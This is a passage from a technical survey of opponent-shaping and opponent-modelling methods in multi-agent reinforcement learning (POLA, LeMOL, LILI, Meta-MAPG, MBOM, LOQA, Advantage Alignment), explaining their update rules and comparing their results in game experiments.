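It is zero when the policy stays the same and grows as y′ moves away from y.

In the single-ReLU example, the opponent's return falls at a rate of 1 as y rises. With β_in at 2, POLA predicts that the opponent's cooperation will fall from 0.5 to 0.38 for both pairs of weights.

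### The invariance theorem

Zhao and colleagues prove that the ideal POLA update is invariant to parameterisation. If two pairs of players start with the same policies, they have the same policies after the update, even if their weights differ. This holds because every term in the two maximisations depends only on the policies.

The theorem assumes that each maximisation has a unique solution. Neural networks strictly violate this assumption, since many settings of the weights produce the same best policy. These ties are harmless because the agent behaves the same way whichever setting it picks, but a tie between two different policies would be a problem, since the result would depend on which one the agent chose. Zhao and colleagues say that non-unique solutions cause no trouble in practice, because their algorithms approach a solution through repeated gradient steps.

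Invariance also does not make POLA's prediction correct. In the example, a naive opponent would move to 0.40 or 0.10, depending on its weights, while POLA predicts 0.38 in both cases. POLA gives a well-defined update to an agent that can see only behaviour, but the agent cannot tell from the two opponents' identical current policies that they learn at different speeds.

### Approximating the ideal update

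The ideal update is usually impossible to calculate exactly. One approximation, outer POLA, predicts the opponent's next policy with a single gradient step, as LOLA does. The agent then repeatedly adjusts its own policy, subject to the penalty on policy distance, until the policy stops changing.

Zhao and colleagues compared outer POLA with LOLA in the memory-one prisoner's dilemma. They ran each combination of method and representation 20 times, using the best settings they found for each. The table gives the average probabilities of cooperation after training, and each pair of last moves lists the agent's own move first. The payoffs are equivalent to those of Foerster and colleagues.

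| Method and policy | First round | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA, table | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| LOLA, neural network | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.06 | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| LOLA, changed basis | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Outer POLA, table | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.96 | 0.13 |
| Outer POLA, neural network | 0.68 | 0.99 | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.02 |
| Outer POLA, changed basis | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.99 | 0.18 |

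LOLA learns tit-for-tat perfectly with a table but mostly defects with a neural network, though it did better with a network when Zhao and colleagues made cooperation more rewarding. Outer POLA learns to reciprocate with all three representations (a table, a neural network and a changed basis), but its behaviour is not fully independent of the representation. It is much more forgiving of a defection with a neural network than with a table. It also had trouble with the changed basis when cooperation was least rewarding, cooperating only 29% of the time after it had defected and its opponent had cooperated.

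### Changing only the opponent model

In that comparison, the representation of both players' policies changed together. Zhao and colleagues also ran a test that kept the agents' own policies as tables and varied only the form of the opponent model. They assumed unlimited data, so each model matched the opponent's policy exactly and any differences came from the representation. The version of POLA in this test took 100 to 200 simulated steps for the opponent at each update.

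| Method and opponent model | First round | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA, table | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| LOLA, neural network | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| LOLA, changed basis | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| POLA, table | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| POLA, neural network | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| POLA, changed basis | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.94 | 0.12 |

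The changed basis here subtracts twice the mutual-defection parameter from the other log-odds. This change makes LOLA agents defect even though their models predict the opponent perfectly, while POLA agents still learn to reciprocate.

However, LOLA did well with a neural network as its opponent model. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the simulated opponent usually moves towards defection in every situation, and that this step is less sensitive to the representation than the agent's own update, which has to learn reciprocity from second derivatives. The redundancy of the opponent's network may therefore explain less of the drop from 80% to 60% than Foerster and colleagues thought. But the Coin Game involves much larger networks and imperfect fits, so this test does not settle the question.

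### The cost of simulated play

For games in which the agent has to estimate returns from samples, Zhao and colleagues use POLA-DiCE, which relies on the DiCE estimator for its derivatives. Each update has four steps:

1. Copy the agent's current policy, and the opponent's policy or the fitted model of it.
2. Simulate a batch of games and move the opponent's copy one gradient step up its penalised return. Repeat this K times.
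3. Simulate another batch and move the agent's copy one step up its own penalised return, differentiating through the opponent's K steps.
4. Reset the opponent's copy and go back to step 2. After M repetitions, adopt the agent's copy as its new policy.

With M at 1 and no penalties, this is LOLA with DiCE. In the main experiments, K is 2 and M is 200, and each batch contains 2,000 games of 50 rounds. One full update therefore takes 600 batches, or 1.2 million simulated games. A LOLA update with one simulated opponent step takes only two batches, but it moves the agent's policy by only one step. POLA needs 1.5 times as many simulated games as LOLA per step of the agent's policy.

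A training run on one graphics processor took 8 to 10 hours in the prisoner's dilemma and about a day in the Coin Game. Zhao and colleagues tried to shorten training by reusing the same simulated games for several updates to the agent's policy, but the agents then learned reciprocity much less consistently.

POLA with opponent modelling (POLA-OM) also has to collect real games. Between full updates, the agent observed 200 batches of 2,000 games, or 20 million rounds, to fit its model of the opponent. Few opponents outside a simulator would play that many rounds without changing their policy.

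### Results in the larger games

In the first of the larger tests, agents played a prisoner's dilemma using recurrent networks, with policies that could react to the entire history of play. Zhao and colleagues averaged the results over ten random seeds. LOLA agents sometimes learned to reciprocate but often learned to always defect. POLA agents almost always cooperated with each other, and they did about as well with a fitted model of the opponent as with its real parameters. They defected with high probability against a program that always defects, so they had not learned to cooperate unconditionally.

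In the Coin Game, POLA agents with access to each other's parameters earned close to the maximum for two cooperating players. POLA agents that fitted a model of the opponent's policy also learned to cooperate, but did so slightly less, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to noise in the fit. Both versions mostly avoided exploitation by a program that takes every coin it can. LOLA agents with access to each other's parameters quickly learned to take every coin, and their later training was unstable. Since these agents did not have to infer the opponent's policy, a bad opponent model cannot explain LOLA's failure in this experiment.

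These results are not comparable with the 80% and 60% of Foerster and colleagues. The earlier software always gave the coin to the red player when both players reached it at the same time, and Zhao and colleagues say the original results cannot be reproduced because of this and other bugs. They also used a different gradient estimator, shorter games and a different type of recurrent network with more hidden units. The gap between 80% and 60% is still evidence about the effect of fitting within the 2018 experiment, but it does not reliably measure how well LOLA plays the Coin Game.

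### What the agent still has to know

Fitting a model of the opponent's policy removes the need to read its parameters, but LOLA-OM and POLA-OM still need its payoffs. POLA-OM uses the opponent's rewards to train a second model, which predicts the opponent's returns. A firm could only estimate its rival's rewards. Zhao and colleagues also warn that pricing programs that learned to reciprocate would in effect be colluding, which could harm their customers.

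The agent also has to know how each combination of moves changes the state of the environment. In a repeated matrix game this is trivial, because the next state is the pair of moves the players have just made. In the Coin Game, the agent has to simulate the whole grid, and Zhao and colleagues gave it the exact rules. They suggest that a learned model of the environment could replace these rules, but its errors would add to those of the opponent model.

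Finally, the agent has to assume a learning rule. LOLA-OM keeps LOLA's assumption that the opponent takes a naive gradient step, while POLA-OM assumes that the opponent improves its return subject to a penalty on large policy changes. Lee and colleagues entered versions of both in their prisoner's dilemma tournament, where both assumed the naive step and came second and fifth of nine. Like two LOLA agents, two POLA agents mispredict each other because neither expects the other to shape its learning.

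Refitting the model updates the agent's estimate of the opponent's current policy. But neither LOLA nor POLA compares the predicted learning step with how the opponent's behaviour actually changed, so a wrong assumption about the learning rule goes uncorrected however long the two agents play.

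## Modelling how the opponent changes: LeMOL, LILI and MBOM

An agent can try to predict the opponent's changes from experience instead of assuming a learning rule. LeMOL and LILI learn the pattern of change from recorded play, and MBOM simulates how the opponent could improve. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes two obstacles to inferring an opponent's policy from the history of play. The policy drifts while the agent collects data, and the opponent may be modelling the agent too, so a complete model would have to include the opponent's model of the agent, and so on without end. All three methods deal with the drift, and MBOM also deals with the first few layers of mutual modelling.

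### LeMOL: a network in place of the learning rule

Davies, Tian and Wang (2020), in *Learning to Model Opponent Learning (Student Abstract)*, assume that the opponent keeps its policy fixed during an episode and updates it afterwards. Their method, LeMOL, predicts the opponent's actions in three steps:

1. After episode k, a recurrent network reads the whole episode forwards and backwards and compresses it into a summary, eₖ. The record contains the agent's observations, actions and rewards, and the opponent's actions.
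2. A second recurrent network uses the summary to update its representation of the opponent, hₖ = f(eₖ, hₖ₋₁).
3. In episode k + 1, the model predicts each of the opponent's actions from hₖ and from what the agent has observed so far in that episode.

The agent's policy takes the predicted action as an extra input.

The function f replaces the learning rule. LeMOL fits f by maximising the probability of the opponent's recorded actions, so f has to capture how what happens in one episode affects the opponent's behaviour in the next. For example, if earlier opponents usually tried a different route after a failure, f can learn to predict that switch.

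The training data must therefore show opponents learning from start to finish. In the experiments of Davies and colleagues, one run lasts 61,024 episodes of 25 moves, or about 1.5 million moves, and LeMOL needs several complete runs to fit its model. Repeated runs are possible in a simulator, which can reset the opponent, but not with an opponent like a rival firm, which learns its market only once.

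In the Keep-Away experiments, LeMOL played a defender that had to block an attacker without being told which of two landmarks the attacker was trying to reach. The attacker learned with MADDPG, a standard multi-agent method in which the network that estimates an agent's returns also receives the other agents' observations and actions during training.

Over 15 runs, LeMOL predicted the attacker's actions more accurately and steadily than a version without the model of learning, and better predictions led to better defence. LeMOL also performed about as well as ordinary MADDPG when it saw only the attacker's actions, not its observations or policy. With an untrained opponent model, the defender played badly and its results were unstable. Davies and colleagues report these results only as curves, so the size of the gains is hard to judge.

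"Learning to Model Opponent Learning" describes LeMOL as independent of the opponent's design and learning method. This is true of the algorithm, which contains no formula for the opponent's update. But every attacker in the experiments learned with MADDPG, so the results do not show whether a trained model could predict an opponent that learns differently.

### LILI: predicting the next strategy

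*Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction* (Xie, Losey and colleagues, 2020) introduces LILI, short for Learning and Influencing Latent Intent. LILI represents the opponent's strategy as a list of eight numbers, z, rather than predicting individual actions. The strategy stays the same during one interaction, such as a single shot in air hockey, and may change before the next.

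An encoder network reads the agent's record of the last interaction and predicts the next z. The agent never observes z, so it has no correct answers to train on. Instead, a decoder network uses the predicted z to predict how the agent's situation will change in the next interaction and what rewards it will receive. These predictions get worse if the encoder leaves out something important about the opponent's next strategy.

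The agent's policy receives the current situation and the predicted z. LILI trains this policy to maximise the discounted sum of rewards over all future interactions, so it can learn to make moves that lower the reward now but lead the opponent to a strategy that is better for the agent.

LILI shapes the opponent using a learned model of how it responds. The firm in the two-firm game did the same when it fitted its rival's response and then chose its own output. LILI doesn't differentiate the opponent's learning rule or need the opponent's payoffs or parameters. It also doesn't need to observe the opponent's actions, as long as they affect the agent's own observations and rewards.

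To separate shaping the opponent from anticipating it, Xie and colleagues also trained a "no influence" version. It predicts the opponent's next strategy in the same way but maximises only the current interaction's reward.

### Trapping a target and blocking a puck

In the first test, the agent moves across a plane towards a hidden target on a circle, and its reward is higher the closer it is to the target. Between interactions the target moves 0.2 radians around the circle, clockwise if the agent ended the last interaction inside the circle and anticlockwise if it ended outside. The agent starts off-centre, so some target positions are easier to reach than others.

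The no-influence version reached the target accurately wherever the target went. LILI stopped short of the target or overshot it to keep the target moving back and forth near the agent's starting point. LILI's final reward averaged −0.72, compared with −0.54 for an agent that could see the target and −5.05 for soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard single-agent method with no model of the target.

LILI performed well under noise, with a reward of −1.72 even when the random variation in the target's steps was as large as the average step. It performed worse when the target reacted to a longer history. Its reward fell to −1.74 when the target's move depended on the last five interactions and to −4.49 when the move depended on the last eleven. SAC earned −5.16 in the eleven-interaction case.

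The second test used two robot arms playing air hockey. The striker aims left, middle or right, and always changes its aim after a shot, moving away from where the blocker last stood. The blocker cannot see where the striker is aiming. It gets 1 point for a block and another point if the shot was on the left, minus a penalty for its distance from the puck.

| Blocker | Shots blocked |
|---|---|
| Random movement | 18% |
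| SAC | 44% |
| LILI | 91% |

SAC learned to defend only one half of the table. LILI also changed where the striker aimed. Against the no-influence version, the shots were spread evenly over the three targets, but against LILI 41% went left. The maximum is 50%, because the striker never aims at the same place twice in a row. LILI averaged a reward of 1.15 per shot, and the no-influence version averaged 1.00.

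This is possible because whenever the puck ends up to the left of the blocker, the striker aims left if its last shot went down the middle, and aims for the middle if its last shot went left. A blocker that always stops the puck with the left edge of its paddle therefore keeps the striker alternating between left and middle.

LILI's shaping worked against the robot, but LILI also learned to block with the edges of its paddle, which made it unreliable against people, whose shots were less precise. Xie and colleagues therefore used the no-influence version in the recorded match against a human expert. It blocked 29 of 40 shots, and SAC blocked 18.

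None of these opponents tries to increase a return. The target and the striker follow fixed rules that turn the agent's last behaviour into their next strategy. In two simulated driving tests, another car similarly moves into the lane the agent last used. In a lunar landing test, the landing pad alternates between two places whatever the agent does. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the strategies of opponents trained by reinforcement learning may not be predictable enough for LILI. Their results show that a learned response model can support shaping, but not that LILI can shape a naive learner.

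### Meta-PG: preparing for the next version of the opponent

Another way to handle a changing opponent is to train an agent to adapt quickly. Al-Shedivat, Bansal and colleagues (2017), in *Continuous Adaptation via Meta-Learning in Nonstationary and Competitive Environments*, treat successive versions of the opponent as a sequence of tasks. Their method, often called Meta-PG, looks for starting parameters θ and step sizes α that prepare the agent for the next task:

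1. The agent plays the opponent's current version with parameters θ.
2. It takes one or more gradient steps on the results, which gives new parameters φ.
3. It plays the opponent's next version with φ.
4. It adjusts θ and α to increase its return in step 3.

The agent thus learns an update that uses experience with the current version of the opponent to prepare for the next. This can work only if the current version's play contains some information about the next one. During training, the agent plays against both versions. In use, it can't play against an earlier version again, so it reuses past games and reweights them to account for the policy that produced them.

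Al-Shedivat and colleagues tested the method in RoboSumo, a simulated wrestling game in which two robots meet for several rounds and may update their policies between rounds. They report that agents trained with it adapted better from little experience than the alternatives. They also had a population of agents compete over several generations, removing losers and copying winners, and the meta-learners did best.

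However, the sequence of opponents does not depend on the agent. *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for Learning to Learn in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes a training set-up in which the opponent's next version comes from another step of self-play that does not involve the agent. Meta-PG can therefore anticipate the opponent's changes but cannot learn to influence them.

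### Meta-MAPG: credit for influencing the opponent

Kim and colleagues add the missing influence in Meta-MAPG, the method that Shcherbinin and colleagues later used to study the choice between equilibria. Both players repeatedly play and take gradient steps. The agent chooses its starting parameters θ₁ to maximise its return after these updates, and the gradient is the average of

G₁ · [∇ log π₁(τ₀) + Σₖ ∇ log π₁(τₖ) + Σₖ ∇ log π₂(τₖ)].

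Here τₖ is the play after k updates, G₁ is the agent's return after the last update, and π₁ and π₂ are the probabilities of the agent's and the opponent's moves under their policies at the time. All gradients are with respect to θ₁.

The first term is the ordinary policy gradient. The second accounts for how θ₁ affects the agent's own later policies. The third accounts for how θ₁ affects the opponent's later policies, and resembles LOLA's shaping term. Without the third term, the formula reduces to Meta-PG.

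In the game over the product xy, the agent wants the product to be high and the opponent wants it to be low. Kim and colleagues let each player take one gradient step with a learning rate of 0.75, so that x becomes x₁ = x + 0.75y and y becomes y₁ = y − 0.75x. The agent chooses x to make the product after the step, x₁y₁, as high as possible. Both methods account for the change in x₁, but Meta-PG treats y₁ as fixed:

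| Method | Gradient for x |
|---|---|
| Meta-PG | y₁ |
| Meta-MAPG | y₁ − 0.75x₁ |

Suppose x starts at 0 and y at 1, so the product after the step is 0.75. Meta-PG raises x as long as y₁ is positive, even though this makes y₁ smaller. It stops at x = 1.33, where y₁ and the product are both zero. Meta-MAPG stops at x = 0.29, where the product is 0.81. Kim and colleagues likewise found in simulations of this game that Meta-PG got worse with training, while Meta-MAPG converged to a winning strategy.

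They then tested both methods in the iterated prisoner's dilemma against new opponents that kept learning by gradient ascent. Meta-MAPG earned a total reward of 13.77 over the series of updates, and Meta-PG earned 6.13. When the opponents differed more from those in training, the totals were 11.12 and 7.60.

These higher rewards came from exploiting the opponent. The Meta-PG agent defected from the start, and its opponent soon learned to defect as well. The Meta-MAPG agent cooperated at first, which encouraged the opponent to cooperate, and then defected. In rock-paper-scissors, Meta-MAPG likewise lost slightly before the first two updates and won more later. Meta-MAPG made little difference in a task where two agents control the front and back legs of one simulated robot, since both receive the same reward and the opponent's learning already benefits the agent.

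Kim and colleagues found that removing either the second or the third term lowered the agent's performance. Shcherbinin and colleagues found almost no benefit from the second term. However, they measured how often both players ended up cooperating, while Kim and colleagues measured one agent's rewards as it adapted.

During training, Meta-MAPG needs access to the opponent's policy parameters, payoffs and learning rule, as LOLA does. A version that instead estimates the parameters from the opponent's actions scored lower but still did better than Meta-PG. After training, the agent adapts using only its own observations and rewards.

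### MBOM: a ladder of imagined opponents

Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Based Opponent Modeling*, combine a fitted opponent model with simulated improvements to it. Their method, MBOM, first trains a policy against a varied set of opponents. It uses the recorded games to fit a model of the environment, which predicts the next situation and the rewards, and a model of the opponent's behaviour, called level 0. During play against a new opponent, the agent repeats these steps:

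1. Refit level 0 to the opponent's latest actions.
2. Simulate the agent's reply to level 0, and search for the opponent's best response to that reply by trying out random sequences of its next few actions.
3. Adjust a copy of level 0 to favour these best responses. The result is level 1. Repeat the process from level 1 to obtain level 2, and so on.
4. Weight the levels by how well they predict the opponent's recent actions, and respond to the weighted mixture.

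Suppose the opponent in rock-paper-scissors has mostly played rock, so level 0 predicts rock. The agent's best response to rock is paper, and the opponent's best response to paper is scissors, so level 1 predicts scissors. By the same reasoning, level 2 predicts paper.

The weights come from Bayes' rule, which multiplies each level's previous weight by the probability it gave to the observed action and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose each level gives its main action a probability of 0.8 and the other two actions 0.1 each, and all three levels start with equal weights. If the opponent plays scissors, level 1's weight rises to 0.8 and the other two weights fall to 0.1 each. The mixture then predicts scissors with probability 0.66, and the agent plays rock. MBOM also averages over recent actions and softens the weights, so a single move has less effect than in this example.

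Yu and colleagues prove that the weights approach the correct probabilities as the record grows, provided the opponent's policy is one of the levels. They acknowledge that no level corresponds to a naive learner, so the proof doesn't cover that case.

Mixing can still produce a good approximation. If the first firm in the two-firm game raises its output to 5, a rival with a learning rate of 0.1 reduces its output from 4 to 3.9, while its best response is 3.5. A mixture with weight 0.8 on the old output and 0.2 on the best response also averages 3.9.

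### Results against fixed, naive and reasoning opponents

Yu and colleagues tested MBOM in two zero-sum games. In the Triangle Game, two players move between three landmarks, and only one reply wins against each landmark the opponent can choose. In One-on-One, a simulated football game, the agent is a goalkeeper facing a shooter.

They used three types of opponent. Fixed opponents never changed. Naive learners kept updating with PPO, a common single-agent method that limits how far the policy moves in each update. Reasoning learners predicted the agent's actions, responded to those predictions, and refitted their models during play. Every agent had 100 episodes to adapt to each opponent.

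The scores in the Triangle Game were:

| Method | Fixed | Naive learner | Reasoning learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA with DiCE | −22.51 | −20.48 | −21.55 |
| PPO | −13.29 | −18.42 | −20.51 |
| Meta-PG | −3.78 | −6.72 | −8.35 |
| Meta-MAPG | −2.01 | −5.76 | −6.14 |
| MBOM | −1.19 | −1.66 | −2.75 |

The goalkeeper's win rates in One-on-One were:

| Method | Fixed | Naive learner | Reasoning learner |
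|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA with DiCE | 33.0% | 25.2% | 18.4% |
| PPO | 40.6% | 21.5% | 25.8% |
| Meta-PG | 41.7% | 35.4% | 28.0% |
| Meta-MAPG | 44.4% | 36.6% | 31.1% |
| MBOM | 59.5% | 51.3% | 64.2% |

MBOM did best in every column. In the Triangle Game, its lead over Meta-MAPG was much larger against opponents that learn or reason than against fixed ones. LOLA beat plain PPO only in football against naive learners, the type of opponent it assumes. Yu and colleagues suggest that LOLA's gradients do not distinguish well enough between unfamiliar opponents. They attribute the weaker football results of Meta-PG and Meta-MAPG to sparse rewards, which arrive only at the end of an episode.

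MBOM without the higher levels is an ordinary model of the opponent's current behaviour. It did about as well as the full method against fixed opponents but worse against the other two types. Yu and colleagues also tried adjusting the higher levels towards random actions instead of best responses. This still worked better than having no higher levels, so part of MBOM's advantage comes from having several different models to mix. The simulated best responses gave a further advantage against reasoning learners.

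The weights do not reliably indicate what kind of opponent the agent is facing. The expected pattern, with most of the weight on level 0 against fixed opponents and on level 1 against reasoning ones, did not always appear. Yu and colleagues attribute this to errors in the opponent and environment models, which higher levels inherit. Adding levels beyond the first two made little difference to the scores.

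MBOM treats several opponents as a single joint opponent. In a chase with three predators, it avoided contact better than the other methods when the predators were learning, especially when they were reasoning. LOLA, Meta-PG and Meta-MAPG did worse than plain PPO against the reasoning predators. Searching for a joint best response takes much more computation as the number of opponents grows.

### What MBOM assumes instead of a learning rule

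MBOM doesn't require the opponent's learning algorithm or learning rate, but it needs the opponent's rewards to search for the opponent's best response. In zero-sum and fully cooperative games, the agent can infer these from its own reward. For all other games, Yu and colleagues assume that the agent can observe the opponent's rewards while it collects experience for its environment model.

A firm would therefore need to know its rival's profits to use MBOM. If the new rival had different costs from the firms in the training data, the model would predict the wrong rewards and the higher levels would contain the wrong best responses.

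MBOM also assumes that the opponent improves by moving towards a best response. This is weaker than assuming a specific update formula, but an opponent could violate it. For example, an opponent that imitates a successful neighbour may move away from its own best response.

The experiments do not test MBOM in a game where the players have separate goals that only partly conflict. The Coin Game normally has this structure, but Yu and colleagues had both agents maximise the sum of their rewards, which removes the incentive to take the other player's coins. MBOM and PPO both learned to cooperate, with MBOM doing slightly better, but LOLA did not within 200 iterations. This shows that MBOM does not hurt performance when the players share a goal, but not that it would lead selfish players to cooperate.

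### Which methods shape their opponents

LeMOL's representation hₖ depends on the agent's own past actions, so the network could in principle compare how the opponent would change after different kinds of play. But LeMOL's policy uses hₖ only to predict the opponent's current actions. The network that estimates the agent's returns doesn't receive hₖ, so it cannot assign a value to moving the opponent to a different stage of learning.

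MBOM's higher levels likewise depend on the agent's policy, because each contains a best response to it. But the agent treats the mixture of levels as fixed when it responds, and its update doesn't reward it for changing them. LeMOL and MBOM therefore only anticipate how the opponent will change, while LILI also shapes that change.

| Method | Access to the opponent | Source of the predicted change | Use |
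|---|---|---|---|
| LeMOL | Actions, over complete learning runs | Fitted recurrent network | Anticipates |
| LILI | Only its effects on the agent's observations and rewards | Fitted encoder | Shapes |
| MBOM | Actions, and rewards unless the game is zero-sum or fully cooperative | Simulated best responses | Anticipates |
| Meta-PG | Games against successive versions | Training on pairs of versions | Anticipates |
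| Meta-MAPG | Parameters (real or fitted), payoffs and learning rule | Derivative of the opponent's updates | Shapes |

Of the five methods, LILI shapes its opponent with the least access, but it needs many interactions with an opponent that keeps changing in the same way. If the striker adopted a new rule for choosing its aim, LILI's predictions would be wrong until it had collected enough new shots to refit the encoder.

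### Successors in 2026

*The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) combines fitting and differentiation in another way. The agent fits differentiable models of the other players to public observations, holds these models fixed, and improves its own policy through simulated play against them. It then collects new observations and refits the models. For larger groups, one shared model can represent all opponents, with a short list of numbers to distinguish them. The gradient can account for how the others react during play, but not for how they will learn, because the models stay fixed while the policy improves. The agent accounts for changes in the others' behaviour due to learning only when it refits the models.

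*Orchestrating Level-K Policies Against Unknown Opponents in Partially-Observable Dynamic Games* (2026) uses a ladder of reasoning levels similar to MBOM's, but it prepares the agent's responses in advance. One version trains a classifier to estimate the opponent's level and selects a pretrained policy accordingly. Another learns from total reward which policy to select, without trying to identify the opponent. This avoids a weakness of the classifier, which counts confusing two levels as an error even when the same policy would be a good reply to both.

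## Shaping through estimated values and beliefs: LOQA, Advantage Alignment and D-BOS

LOLA and POLA shape an opponent by simulating changes to its policy parameters, or to those of a fitted model. LOQA and Advantage Alignment use the opponent's estimated returns instead, and D-BOS uses its beliefs. These three methods avoid LOLA's second derivatives, but they assume something about how the opponent chooses its actions or forms its beliefs.

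### LOQA: predicting behaviour from values

Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues (2024), in *LOQA*, assume that an opponent chooses an action more often the more it expects to earn from it. LOQA stands for Learning with Opponent Q-Learning Awareness. If Q₂(s, b) is the opponent's expected return from action b in situation s, its predicted policy is

π̂₂(b | s) = exp Q₂(s, b) / Σ exp Q₂(s, b′),

where the sum runs over all the actions b′ it could take. This is a softmax, a formula that turns any list of values into probabilities.

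The opponent's Q-values depend on how the agent plays, so the agent can influence the predicted policy. In the simplified prisoner's dilemma from the discussion of LOLA, where p and q are the agent's probabilities of cooperating after the opponent cooperates and defects, the opponent's two Q-values differ by 1.92(p − q) − 1. The softmax gives these predictions:

| Agent's policy (p / q) | Q-value of cooperating minus defecting | Predicted cooperation |
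|---|---|---|
| 0.5 / 0.5 | −1 | 27% |
| 0.75 / 0.25 | −0.04 | 49% |
| 1 / 0 | +0.92 | 72% |

The agent can differentiate the prediction with respect to p and q without knowing anything about the opponent's parameters.

In larger games, the agent estimates the opponent's Q-value for an action by adding up the discounted rewards the opponent received after taking it. Those rewards depend partly on the agent's own later moves, so the agent can estimate how its parameters affected them the way it estimates an ordinary policy gradient. For actions the opponent did not take, the agent needs a critic. Aghajohari and colleagues give the agent the opponent's real critic, but note that it could use its own estimate instead.

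The update is then

∇V₁ = E[Σₜ A₁(t) ∇(log π₁(aₜ | sₜ) + log π̂₂(bₜ | sₜ))],

where aₜ and bₜ are the two players' actions. A₁(t) is the agent's advantage, the difference between its return after these actions and its average return from that situation. The first logarithm gives the ordinary policy gradient. The second gives the shaping term, which changes the agent's policy so that opponent moves with a positive advantage for the agent become more attractive to the opponent.

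### LOQA in the Coin Game

Aghajohari and colleagues trained each agent against itself and against stored earlier versions of itself. Without self-play or without the stored versions, the agents cooperated less with each other and were easier to exploit.

On the usual 3 × 3 grid, two LOQA agents averaged 0.30 points per step, close to the 0.35 of two unconditional cooperators. Against a program that takes every coin, LOQA averaged −0.05 and POLA −0.03. LOQA trained in 2 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 8 hours for POLA. An appendix lists only 15 minutes for LOQA's Coin Game runs, so the exact speedup is unclear. LOQA is faster because it calculates its update from games already played, without simulating learning steps.

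The difference was larger on bigger grids, where an agent needs several moves to retaliate for a stolen coin. Aghajohari and colleagues set a threshold that required agents both to cooperate with each other and to resist a constant defector. All three LOQA runs met it on every grid up to 6 × 6, and two of the three met it on the 7 × 7 grid. No run of POLA or M-FOS (a method that learns how to shape over whole training runs) met it on any grid larger than 3 × 3. However, Aghajohari and colleagues chose the threshold in light of LOQA's high returns on large grids, and they used the published settings for POLA and M-FOS instead of tuning them for each grid.

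### Where the softmax prediction can fail

LOQA's formula has no parameter for how strongly the opponent reacts to differences in value. If all the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma doubled, the predicted rate of cooperation against tit-for-tat would rise from 72% to 86%, even though the best action would stay the same. An opponent that always takes its best action would cooperate every time with either set of payoffs.

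The formula also ignores the time an opponent needs to adjust. A naive learner that cooperates half the time and has a learning rate of 0.1 would reach 59% cooperation after one step against tit-for-tat, not 72%. If the opponent learns slowly, reciprocating therefore lowers the agent's reward for longer than LOQA predicts before it brings any benefit.

Aghajohari and colleagues acknowledge that LOQA cannot shape opponents whose behaviour does not follow their own values. One such opponent is the constant defector in the Coin Game, which LOQA's agents faced only after training. The result shows that the agents' trained policies are hard to exploit, but not what would happen if they trained with such an opponent.

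### Advantage Alignment: multiplying two advantages

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, simplify LOQA's shaping term until only the two players' advantages remain. The agent uses an ordinary policy gradient but replaces its advantage in round t with

A*(t) = A₁(t) + βγ [Σ_{k<t} γ^(t−k) A₁(k)] A₂(t).

The term in brackets is the discounted sum of the agent's past advantages, A₂(t) is the opponent's current advantage, and β sets how strongly the agent expects the opponent to react to its own returns.

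The product multiplies the agent's past advantages by the opponent's current advantage because the agent can reward an opponent's move only after seeing it. If the opponent's move in round k was good for the agent, and the agent now does something good for the opponent, the opponent's return from that move goes up and the opponent learns to make it more often.

LOQA's shaping term has nearly the same form, but it multiplies each past advantage by 1 − π̂₂, which gives little weight to moves the opponent was almost certain to make. Duque and colleagues drop this factor by ignoring the denominator of the softmax. Their method therefore needs no list of possible actions and works when actions are continuous, such as the size of a bid.

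### A two-round example

Take two rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with γ at 1 and β at 2. Both players choose at random with equal odds, so each expects −1.5 points per round, and a player's advantage in a round is its payoff plus 1.5. Suppose the agent cooperates in the first round and the opponent cooperates in the second. The other two moves can vary:

| Opponent's first move | Agent's second move | Agent's past advantage | Opponent's present advantage | Product | Modified advantage |
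|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.25 | 1 |
| Cooperate | Defect | +0.5 | −1.5 | −0.75 | 0 |
| Defect | Cooperate | −1.5 | +0.5 | −0.75 | −1 |
| Defect | Defect | −1.5 | −1.5 | +2.25 | 6 |

The modified advantage is the agent's own advantage in the second round, 0.5 for cooperating and 1.5 for defecting, plus twice the product. After the opponent has cooperated, cooperation scores higher, so the agent learns to cooperate in return. After the opponent has defected, defection scores much higher because the product of two negative numbers is positive, so the agent learns to retaliate. If β were below 1, the agent would learn to defect in both cases.

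Once both players expect cooperation, another cooperative round is no better than expected, so the product falls to zero and stays there until someone defects. Duque and colleagues present a theorem that the shaping term vanishes at every Nash equilibrium, so it does not move players who have already reached one. This is easiest to see when no player randomises, because every return then matches what the player expected. LOLA's shaping term, in contrast, can push players away from an equilibrium. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, so Advantage Alignment has to steer the players towards cooperation before they settle into defecting.

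Another theorem rewrites LOLA's update as a policy gradient with products of the two players' advantages. It requires the gradients of the log-probabilities of all the opponent's actions, in all situations, to have length 1 and be perpendicular to each other. No policy meets this condition exactly, because the probabilities in each situation sum to 1, so their gradients depend on one another. The theorem shows that the methods are related, but not that they are interchangeable in practice.

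### Negotiation and a shared orchard

Duque and colleagues' agents learned a policy close to tit-for-tat in the iterated prisoner's dilemma and performed about as well as LOQA in the Coin Game. The two larger tests are more informative about what the simpler formula makes possible.

In the negotiation game, each player bids between 0 and 5 for every item. A player that bids p for an item it values at v receives pv / max(5, p + p′), where p′ is the other player's bid. Every item is worth 5 to one player and 1 to the other. A restrained player bids 5 for the items it values highly and 1 for the rest, while a greedy player bids 5 for everything. With equal numbers of both kinds of item, the formula gives these average rewards per item:

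| | Opponent restrained | Opponent greedy |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent restrained** | 2.17 / 2.17 | 1.33 / 2.33 |
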